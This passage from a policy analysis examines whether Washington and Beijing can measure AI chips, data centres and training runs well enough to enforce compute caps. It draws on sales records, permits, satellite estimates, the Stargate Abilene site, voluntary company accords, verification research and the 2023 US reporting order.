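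Koopmanschap and Barten would start tracking chips earlier, at the factory. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory, and only three firms make that memory. But TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three memory makers are South Korean. American officials can question the chip designers directly, but would need foreign companies or governments to confirm the designers' production numbers. Beijing needs less foreign help to confirm Huawei's numbers, because the factories that make Huawei's chips are increasingly Chinese.

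None of these ledgers belongs to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has records of chips that need a licence to leave the country, but a domestic purchase, such as Microsoft buying chips for a site in Wisconsin, does not need an export licence. Sales records also do not cover chips that a buyer diverts after the sale.

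### Securities filings

Listed companies report their capital spending and large purchase commitments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. These are the only records in the table that routinely go straight to a federal agency. Large companies have 40 days after the end of a quarter to file, so spending from the first days of a quarter may not become public for more than four months. A company that misstates its spending risks prosecution and investor lawsuits, which makes these figures more reliable than those in a press release.

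The companies' capital spending figures measure dollars rather than compute, and they do not separate AI from everything else. In 2025 Microsoft made about $110 billion in capital investments, Google $90 billion and Meta $72 billion. Amazon spent more than any of them, but a large minority of its capital spending goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

Epoch uses the filings mainly as a check. For example, analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11 per cent in 2024. If that share had held in 2025, the proportion of Meta's capital spending going to Nvidia would have fallen while Meta was building AI data centres as fast as it could. Epoch thought this unlikely and raised its estimate to about 13 per cent. When it instead estimated chip purchases from total capital spending, it got about 11 per cent for Meta and 18 per cent for Microsoft, against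 final estimates of 13 and 21. So two reasonable methods differ by about 15 per cent for companies with audited accounts and a single main chip supplier.

### Permits, utilities and satellite images

Local records are the earliest sign of a new site. A data centre needs an air-quality permit for its backup diesel generators, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their total capacity is often close to the site's peak power demand, but it can be much smaller at the largest sites. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the facility's owner. Many local governments publish these documents online, but coverage varies, and companies often change their plans after filing.

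Utilities and grid operators also receive requests for large amounts of power. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new load announcements in 2024, many of them for large data centres. Some developers now avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, so the utility may have only a partial record of a site's demand. At least three of the seven American sites in Stargate, a data-centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, will use gas plants on site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). But gas turbines need an air-quality permit, so another office receives the information.

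Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts around the clock, but a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine might do the same, so a large power demand does not identify an AI cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the federal Energy Information Administration of 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. This suggests that a federal agency can compile an inventory of computing sites if it chooses to, though mining sites are less varied than data centres.

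Satellite images help distinguish data centres from other buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database lists three signs: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, multiplies by the estimated capacity of each, and divides by an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting. This gives the power of the computing equipment, which it divides by the power needed per chip to estimate the number of chips. If the company has not named its chips, Epoch AI infers the type from what the company was buying at the time.

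The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, while the cooling water flow given in a permit document converts to about 212 megawatts. The method can also produce large errors. Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and first estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of its size. Some Amazon buildings that can house tens of thousands of chips have no obvious external cooling. Epoch expects its estimate of a site's computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80 per cent of the time.

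Satellite images also cannot establish what a building is for. In April 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Meta's Prometheus site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents after an industry expert told its researchers that one building was not for AI and that five others were not where Meta had installed 129,000 H100s (Epoch AI, *Changelog*).

Epoch estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute in December 2026, with a range from 30 to 79 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten found that an earlier version covered only 15 per cent. Much of the missing compute is probably in sites under 100 megawatts, which attract less attention. A classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this is a single analysis. If it holds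 up, satellite images can reveal data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, close to CAICT's benchmark.

Outside trackers also disagree about the biggest sites. Epoch finds that Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, was the first to reach 1 gigawatt, whereas the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so federal officials could presumably buy it and compare it with Epoch's findings.

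### Stargate Abilene

Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, is among the best-documented AI data centres in the world. The infrastructure company Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. It had 824 megawatts of computing equipment and 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 1 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Epoch AI derived these figures from satellite and drone images, an air permit application, a state construction filing and statements from Crusoe and Oracle.

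The chip count depends on whether 400,000 refers to Nvidia's Blackwell chips or to its GB200 boards, which carry two Blackwell chips each. Crusoe disclosed 50,000 Blackwell chips per building, or 400,000 for the eight buildings. But the companies planned for 400,000 GB200 boards, or 800,000 chips, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*.

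Power figures help show whether each building holds 50,000 or 100,000 chips. Nvidia rates the chip at up to 1,200 watts, and Epoch multiplies that by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server and other computing equipment. By this estimate, 50,000 chips need about 104 megawatts and 100,000 need about 209. Oracle told investors in September that six buildings came to 618 megawatts, or 103 each, so each building almost certainly holds about 50,000 chips. An official with only the announcement would have overestimated the site's chip count by a factor of two.

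Total power is less certain because it includes cooling. Epoch had six estimates, from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. That puts the whole site at about 1.2 gigawatts, with a range of 1.1 to 1.5. The local utility's records would not be enough to check this estimate because Crusoe, which draws mainly on the Texas grid, has also installed gas turbines with an initial capacity of 360 megawatts, according to permit documents cited by the data-centre tracker Cleanview.

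Dates have been a bigger source of error than chips or power. On 17 April 2026, Epoch estimated that four buildings were running, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Five days later, an Oracle post implied that only two were running, so the published figure had been twice the real one. Epoch then moved its date for the next two buildings to late May. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026), citing a Crusoe press release, reported that they were still not online in June, although the planned date in the building permits was March. Epoch's revised date may also have been too early.

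The latest figure has the same weakness. Oracle's September statement covers only six of the eight buildings, or about 764,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch estimated when the last two would open by noting that Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and assuming the same seven months to completion. But the seven months come from an April opening for Building 3, and Epoch now dates that opening to late May, which would move the opening of the last two buildings to late November. Epoch's most recent satellite image of the site was from 27 July, so at the start of November its published total included 255,000 H100-equivalents that nobody outside the project had confirmed.

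All this evidence is about facilities and chips. Epoch knows that OpenAI uses the Abilene site but not what the company does there, which is a serious gap because the site is so large. At its peak rated speed, Abilene could perform 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the total for the 90-day run of 10,000 H100s described earlier, in about 21 hours.

### What companies have promised to tell

Federal officials could learn about workloads if developers volunteered the information. American developers have made several public promises since 2023, but mostly about model safety.

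In the first of these, 15 companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). They promised to test models before release, share information about risks with governments and other companies, and publish what their models can and cannot do. They did not promise to report chips, clusters or the size of training runs.

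Testing agreements give the government more concrete information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies let CAISI test models before and after release and may supply versions with weaker safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

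CAISI therefore has the advantage of access to unreleased models from five important developers, though Meta is not among them. The published terms cover the models but not the clusters that trained them. Testing what a model can do gives only a rough guide to how many operations went into it, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute.

In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss a new voluntary framework for reviewing models. The government has kept the rules private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), so outsiders cannot check whether they cover compute.

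The following month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working inside a developer could probably find out how large a training run is, which makes this the most promising of the voluntary measures for seeing workloads. But they would not work for the government, so officials would learn about a run only if the evaluators' terms allowed them to share the information.

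Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check their internal controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results.

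Under the accord, information goes from engineers to the internal team, the auditor and the board, and no step requires a company to send it to the government. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The published text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, has no commitment on compute, but it leaves open the possibility of Congress or regulators later writing the steps into law.

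The list of signatories is also not well suited to tracking compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, did not sign. Nvidia signed, but its promises cover AI models, not its sales records.

### Gathering the information from a few firms

The main objection to this view is that the information exists in the United States but the federal government does not have it. Microsoft and Oracle have their inventories, Nvidia has its sales records, Texas has permits and Epoch has its own dataset. Even the Federal Reserve's economists relied on Epoch's data. Most of the evidence above therefore counts in Washington's favour only if officials could collect the information quickly.

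Supporters of this view can reply that the data would be easy to collect because so few companies own the chips. Officials could ask the seven companies behind the leading developers to list their sites, the chips at each and any customer using more than, say, 10,000 chips. They could ask Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for deliveries by final customer over the same period. If a company listed fewer chips than it had received, officials would ask where the rest were. Companies already keep most of these records to run their businesses, so a first answer might take only weeks.

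The comparison between lists is the most persuasive part of the reply. To hide a cluster of 50,000 chips, Oracle would need its inventory to match Nvidia's ledger, the server maker's invoices, Crusoe's construction records and its own audited accounts. Chinese officials can collect similar records, but American companies already publish enough to let outsiders catch mistakes, as Oracle's post did at Abilene. Independent records also make it harder for a company to change what it reports once a cap gives it a reason to.

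The answers would go out of date quickly. Abilene alone grew from about 255,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026 to an estimated one million in November, so officials would have to ask again at least every quarter. They would also need to define what counts as a developer's compute. Anthropic pays for the computing behind its models when other companies' products run them, whereas before 2026 OpenAI left that cost to Microsoft, its partner. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounts and estimates that including or excluding this computing could change a developer's total by 10 to 25 per cent. Without a common definition, officials could not compare companies' figures even if the companies answered honestly.

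Speed also depends on whether companies would cooperate. A request for chip inventories is more intrusive than anything in the accord, and companies treat the arrangement at a particular site as a commercial secret. If some refused, officials would need legal authority to compel them, so it matters what authority remains from the 2023 reporting order.

Even with full cooperation, the cross-checks would be weakest for Google, which trains mostly on its own chips in its own data centres. Broadcom could confirm how many chips it supplied, and utilities could confirm how much power the data centres used, but neither would have a record of the training.

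## The case that neither sees what a compute cap would require

Officials in both capitals know where most of the big data centres are, or could find out from records such as energy files in Hohhot and air permits in Texas. A compute cap, however, limits the computing done inside a data centre or the amount of compute in the whole country, and on the third view neither government can routinely check these. Neither has a regular record of the jobs the chips are running, and neither could count the country's chips on a given day to within a few per cent.

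This view comes mainly from researchers who study verification, or how to check that someone is following a rule. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed dozens of methods and concluded that the vast majority would need years of research before use. They knew of no central tracking of the millions of existing AI chips apart from public estimates. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, surveyed the field with the help of AI agents and still considered the technical tools unready in December 2026 (*Recent work on AI workload verification*, 2026).

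Most of this research is about treaties, in which one state checks another, and it does not rank Beijing against Washington. A government checking its own companies has an easier job, because it can send inspectors into a building without a foreign state's consent. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often make up for missing technology. The argument that neither government sees enough for a compute cap is therefore most convincing as a claim about what they can see now, and it leaves open how much they could see if they tried.

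### What each kind of cap requires

To enforce a per-run cap, officials need the number and type of chips, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Developers train models in stages and sometimes at more than one site, so officials also need to know which jobs contributed to the same model. The law would have to define which stages count. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare bans initial training above 10^24 operations and sets a separate limit of 10^23 for later training.

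A lower cap requires officials to watch much more closely. Four of the proposals include a strict limit per run, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running uninterrupted at peak 16-bit speed would reach the lowest limit in 28 hours and the highest in just over three years. Officials enforcing the lowest limit would need almost continuous records from every medium-sized cluster.

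Enforcing a per-cluster cap requires knowing where the chips are, how many there are, what type they are, and how they are connected. Two of the proposals would ban clusters above 10^19 or 10^20 operations per second (about 10,000 or 100,000 H100s). The connections determine whether a building full of chips is one cluster or many. Scher and Thiergart describe a hall in which chips have fast links within groups of 128 and very slow links outside them. These chips could efficiently run models that answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. An inspector who only counted chips would mistake the hall for one big cluster, and could mistake two buildings joined by a fast link for separate clusters.

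A national cap requires a starting census and a record of every change since:

chips in the country = census + domestic production + imports − exports − retirements

To total a country's compute, officials would have to decide whether to count what domestic companies rent abroad and whether to leave out what foreign companies rent in the country. New chips are easier to count because, according to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder, and any chip the census misses would stay uncounted until its owner scraps it. Without updates, the census would fall 6 per cent behind in about 18 days at the current growth rate of the world's compute.

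### Cloud records and customer checks

Cloud providers already hold the most useful records for a per-run cap. Heim and colleagues describe two ways to use these records to estimate how many operations a customer has run. The simpler one multiplies the peak speed of the rented chips by the rental time and an assumed rate of use. It needs only billing data, which customers would find very hard to alter. The other uses measurements from the hardware, such as the chips' activity counters or the amount of data moving in and out of their memory.

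Both methods give an upper limit on the compute used in a run, because some of the operations may have been for other work. That can be enough to clear a customer, since a company that never rented enough chips for long enough cannot have broken the cap with that provider. Few customers rent on the scale of a frontier run, so officials could use billing data to rule out nearly all of them, then question the rest.

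Providers can look at how chips behave to distinguish training from inference. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of communication between them and little internet traffic. In an earlier study, software trained on data from an MIT computing centre identified AI jobs across ten types of model with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that real clouds would match this, because researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high, since some of the errors would lead to false reports to a regulator.

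Some developers might also split or alter their jobs to stay under a threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, concludes that this evasion can likely be detected, under realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can observe. But each provider has records only of its own customers' jobs. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer is computing as well as the running total, so that a very large cluster rented for a short time would still attract attention. Someone, most obviously a government, would then have to add up the totals from different providers.

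Know-your-customer duties require a provider to establish who is renting its compute and who ultimately owns the renter. Heim and colleagues think this is feasible if providers adopt the stricter checks that banks make on high-risk clients. Officials can learn from these checks whom to question, but not what the compute is being used for.

BIS now uses such checks abroad. Under a rule it issued on 16 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. BIS treats a data centre that doesn't answer questions about its customers as a potential violator. The rule does not currently cover data centres in the United States, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. For now, BIS is likely to learn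 more about a Chinese developer renting in Malaysia than about one renting in Virginia. The rule also doesn't help identify American developers that rent from American clouds, and a domestic cap would mostly concern those developers.

### Inspections and chip location checks

Governments could use inspections sooner than any other instrument. In Scher and Thiergart's version, owners declare their data centres and the chips in each, a regulator keeps a register, and inspectors visit to confirm that a random sample of the chips is there. Cameras can monitor the chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart rate the register itself as highly feasible within a year.

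This would establish that declared chips are where their owners said they were, but not what the chips were computing or whether there were others that nobody had declared. The workload for inspectors also depends heavily on the smallest site they must cover. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds worldwide above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit hundreds of sites regularly, but visiting tens of thousands would be much harder.

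Chips could also report their own location. A chip would exchange messages with servers in known places, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, so the check would fail if someone stole the key. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough against the most capable states. In 2024 they expected more secure chips to take at least two years. A separate security module fitted next to each chip might take one or two years to develop and another to install widely.

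Location checks would be most useful for a national cap, because they could confirm that chips on the register had not left the country. For a per-cluster cap, officials would want to know which building the chips were in and how they were connected, and checks with a radius of 150 kilometres are far too coarse for that.

### Power and satellite monitoring

Satellite images and utility records can help officials find sites above about 10 megawatts, but neither can show whether the chips are training a model.

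Measurements closer to the chip can distinguish training from inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a current-sensing coil to record the current a GPU drew over 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the work permitted in the test, idling and inference, so the method needed no examples of cheating. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

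These results are impressive but hard to apply to a whole data centre. If each chip in a cluster of 10,000 had its own sensor with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. They could ignore isolated alarms, since a large run would trigger thousands at once, but Kimpson's test does not show how well that would work. The method also depends on a trustworthy recording of permitted work. An incomplete recording produces constant alarms, which inspectors would notice, but a corrupt one can cause the monitor to miss training without any sign of a problem, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording.

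The test also assumed that all training was prohibited. A per-run cap would allow smaller training runs, so officials would need to know a run's size as well as its type.

Operators could instead prove what their chips had computed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that mathematically proves that a particular mixture-of-experts (MoE) model generated a particular reply. A verifier can check the proof of a 1,024-token request in about 17 seconds, but producing proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as generating the replies. Proving one reply in a hundred would therefore take nearly three-quarters as much GPU time as generating all the replies. Proving one in a thousand might be practical. Even then, the proofs would cover only the replies, and an auditor would still have to account for the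 rest of the chips' time.

All these methods work only on chips that officials already know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking AI work in rival states, acknowledges that it requires reliable chip tracking but leaves that problem out of scope.

### Company ledgers

The most direct way to learn how a company uses its chips is to require the company to record it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log every job in chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they worked. Each entry would include the type of chip, the time and the person or customer responsible. Entries for research jobs would also record the code and data, and entries for inference jobs would record the model and the number of tokens. The company would convert different chips into a common unit, estimate how much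 of its capacity was idle, and sort the jobs by purpose.

The company would then publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of its own error. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classified as not making its models more capable. A third-party auditor would check the summary. Dean and Larsen would first put the summary in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and then move it as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties.

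They want to limit how a company divides its compute. In their example, research that makes models more capable falls from 66 per cent of the total to 20 per cent, and serving customers rises to 51 per cent. But the same ledger would also be useful for a per-run cap, because officials could add up the chip-hours of all the jobs that went into one model.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that auditors would have to check both that the compute they can see was used as the company claims and that the company has no other compute. Nvidia's sales records would help with the second check, as would cloud providers' bills for developers that rent compute.

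For the first job, auditors do not have to understand every entry. Scher and Thiergart describe a process in which the auditor starts with all the chip-hours a site could have supplied and subtracts those it has verified, for instance by rerunning a sample of declared jobs on trusted machines. The size of the remainder matters most, because if it is too small for a prohibited run, the company has complied, however it used those chip-hours.

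Dean and Larsen say the basic version of their proposal would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under significant pressure, but this is a projection for a system that companies have yet to build. They wrote the proposal quickly, and in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) they say they are not very confident in any given detail. They also acknowledge that no crisp definition separates capabilities research from other research, and that executives might lie or staff might mislead them.

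Six per cent may be significant here, though it is small for most accounting purposes. If it means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company limited to using 20 per cent for capabilities research could be using 26 per cent, almost a third more than allowed.

### A 6 per cent error in a country with a million chips

Suppose a country has one million H100-equivalents and its government's count of their use is wrong by 6 per cent, leaving 60,000 chips unaccounted for. At 16-bit precision, those chips could perform about 6 × 10^19 operations per second. They would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2023 US reporting order, in about 19 days at full speed, or about 55 days at a more realistic 35 per cent of peak.

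Heim and colleagues give a longer time for almost the same run. They calculate that 60,000 H100s would need 90 days at 34 per cent of peak speed, which implies about 630 trillion operations per second for each chip, two-thirds of its 16-bit rating. The 55-day figure may therefore be too low. But a developer who could train with 8-bit numbers throughout would need half as long.

The example depends on other assumptions. Dean and Larsen's 6 per cent applies to a company's disclosures, and a national count could be more accurate or much less accurate. The example also assumes that every error hides compute, although some companies would report too much by mistake. Most importantly, it assumes that one developer controls all 60,000 chips and can connect them. If 20 companies held equal shares, each would have 3,000 chips and would need about three years to finish the run alone.

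The same error matters more under a low cap than a high one. At 35 per cent of peak speed, the 60,000 chips would reach a cap of 10^25 operations in under six days, before a fortnightly report was due. They would take about a year and a half to reach a cap of 10^27, so auditors would have dozens of chances to notice.

The same percentage error also leaves more compute unexplained in the country that has more of it. If the United States has 72 per cent of a world stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a 6 per cent error there is about 740,000. For China, which is estimated to have 2.7 to 4.6 million, the same error is 160,000 to 280,000. Washington would therefore need a count at least two and a half times as accurate as Beijing's to leave the same amount unexplained.

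### Which office would need each piece of information

Most of the offices in the table are inferred from work they already do. The exception is BIS, whose November rule gives it responsibility for compute rented across borders, though only for Chinese companies renting abroad.

| Information | Cap that needs it | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in each run, including later stages | Per run | CAC for the model, MIIT for cloud records | CAISI for the model, BIS for cloud records |
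| Which jobs at different sites belong to one run | Per run | MIIT | BIS |
| Location and power of large sites | Per cluster | NDRC and local development commissions | Energy Information Administration |
| Number and type of chips at each site | Per cluster, national | MIIT | BIS |
| Connections between chips | Per cluster | MIIT | BIS |
| Domestic chip production | National | MIIT | BIS |
| Imports and exports | National | Customs | Customs, and BIS for licensed exports |
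| Compute rented across borders | National | MIIT | BIS |
| Retired chips | National | MIIT | BIS |

Beijing is closer to having the information on sites that a cap would require, because of its energy files and MIIT's new monitoring system. In Washington, the Energy Information Administration could probably do for AI data centres what it did for cryptocurrency mines, but BIS would have to extend its work from exports to chips that never leave the country.

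Neither government is close to meeting the requirements in the first two rows. The CAC and CAISI examine models, but cloud providers hold the bills that could show the number of operations. In both countries, someone would have to match a model to the chips that trained it, and no office now appears to have information on both.

Connections between chips may be the most neglected item, since neither Chinese energy reports nor American permits seem to cover them. An inspector could check the cabling during a visit, but only if the law required it.

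### Whether a few sites are enough

A critic could reply that a government doesn't need this much precision, because very few sites can do the training that a cap is meant to stop. Even 300,000 H100s, at 35 per cent of peak speed, would need nearly four months for a run of 10^27 operations. MIIT counts only 52 centres in China with more than 10,000 AI chips, and seven American companies own most of the compute behind the leading American developers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capabilities research. Under that system, a few thousand unregistered chips at a university would hardly matter.

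Lifland answers that a rule for the known sites is only as reliable as the evidence that there are no others. A developer who wanted to break the rule would use compute that auditors are not monitoring. Even if only large training runs required approval, officials would have to confirm that no unmonitored data centre was doing one. The critic's list of important sites therefore depends on something like the census the critic hopes to avoid.

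Scher and Thiergart partly agree with the critic. They think searching for data centres may be effective if only those with more than 50,000 chips matter. But they consider it less reliable than tracking chips, partly because better distributed training methods will let separate sites work together. They warn that once a cap exists, sites with as few as 5,000 chips might contribute to a large run. Koopmanschap and Barten add that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability. A cap would have to fall over time to keep covering the same capabilities, and each reduction would bring more and smaller sites into scope.

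Lifland also objects that if a government delays only the largest runs, researchers can continue to improve their methods in smaller experiments. Those improvements would accumulate and could produce a sudden jump in capabilities when a large run went ahead. To slow research as well, officials would need to see how companies use their compute across thousands of ordinary jobs, and a list of the biggest sites would be of little help.

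For a cap of around 10^27 operations, the critic has the better argument today, because so few sites could exceed it in a reasonable time that officials could watch them individually. That approach fails at 10^25, where a cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a run of that size in about a month, and it also fails under a national cap. A government could begin with a high cap and a short list of sites while it builds the chip register. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the register would take less than a year, but they assume that owners must declare their chips, and neither country now has a general rule that requires this.

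## The 2023 US reporting order and the powers that remain

For about a year, the United States required some companies to report their AI compute. President Biden created the requirement by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In between, officials sent out one compulsory survey and drafted a permanent rule. The survey and the draft rule are good evidence of how much Washington can compel companies to report, how quickly, and for how long.

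### The order and the survey

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Under Section 4.2, the Commerce Secretary had to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk. These companies had to report their training activities, who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), how they protected those weights, and the results of expert tests for dangerous behaviour. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The cluster requirement was more useful for a compute cap because it would have given the government a register of the biggest clusters.

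Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. A president can obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as far as it is necessary or appropriate to administer the act. He can also inspect companies' premises, take sworn testimony and require companies to keep records. The power explicitly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. A 2012 order delegated it to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS, which regularly surveys industries that matter to the military.

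BIS sent its mandatory AI survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. It later explained that it had surveyed companies it identified as developing or planning to develop the models covered by the order, and that the answers covered the requirements of section 4.2(a). That implies it collected information about clusters as well as models. The number of companies, their names and their answers are still secret. The DPA forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

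BIS chose survey recipients based on their models, so a cloud company that owned large clusters but trained no large models of its own may not have received the survey, even though the order covered its clusters.

### The terms of the proposed rule

The survey was a one-off. To make reporting regular, BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. A company would have had to notify BIS if it did either of the following, or planned to within six months:

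- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster whose machines are connected at more than 300 gigabits per second and whose theoretical maximum speed exceeds 10^20 operations per second

Notices were due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. After receiving one, BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify a complete one. A company that had reported once would have to confirm every quarter that it had nothing new, and could stop only after seven such quarters in a row.

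The questions had to cover training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights, the results of safety tests, and other matters of safety or national security. These topics all concern models, and the list omits the location and speed of clusters, which the 2023 order specifically required owners to report. BIS could have added questions about these because the list was only a minimum. The list also omits the number of operations in each run, so a company would have had to report that a run exceeded 10^26 operations, but not by how much unless BIS asked.

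BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The range is strangely wide for an agency that had already surveyed the industry, and BIS may have kept it vague to protect the survey's confidentiality. BIS put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies, which would have been light by the standards of federal reporting.

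### The size of a reportable cluster

The proposed threshold of 10^20 operations per second is a peak rating "without sparsity", a technique that lets a chip skip multiplications by zero. Chipmakers often advertise speeds that assume sparsity, which probably explains why the CSIS paper's figure for the H100 is twice Epoch's.

The proposal did not specify a number format. At 16-bit precision, an H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second, so the threshold is:

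10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s

At 8-bit precision, where the H100 is twice as fast, the threshold is about 50,500 chips. The order refers to the theoretical maximum for AI training, in integer or floating-point operations, so the lower threshold is probably the better reading for any chip that can train with 8-bit numbers. An owner with 80,000 H100s could have argued for the higher threshold to avoid reporting. A site as large as Huawei's at Horinger would be reportable only under the lower threshold.

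A cluster at the threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or 33 days at 35 per cent of peak.

BIS also proposed changing which machines count as one cluster. Until Commerce set its own definition, the 2023 order counted only machines in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. BIS proposed dropping the single-site condition and raising the minimum speed to 300. The machines would only have to be "transitively" connected, so if A has a fast link to B, and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster even without a link between A and C. This would have covered several buildings joined by fast links. But an owner could have avoided reporting by using slower connections, though this would have slowed training somewhat.

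### What officials would have learned

The two triggers work well together for the largest projects. If an American developer trained a model on 150,000 rented H100s, the developer would report the run and the owner would report the cluster, so BIS could compare the two reports. In other cases, BIS would receive one report or none. The H100 counts in the table are clearly above or clearly below the threshold in both number formats.

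| Case | Developer reports the run | Owner reports the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| US developer trains past 10^26 operations on 150,000 H100s rented from a US cloud | Yes | Yes |
| US developer does the same on chips that a foreign company owns abroad | Yes | No |
| US company uses 150,000 connected H100s only for inference | No | Yes |
| US company has ten unconnected clusters of 40,000 H100s and keeps every run below 10^26 | No | No |
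| Foreign company trains past 10^26 on 40,000 H100s in Virginia, rented from a US cloud | No | No |

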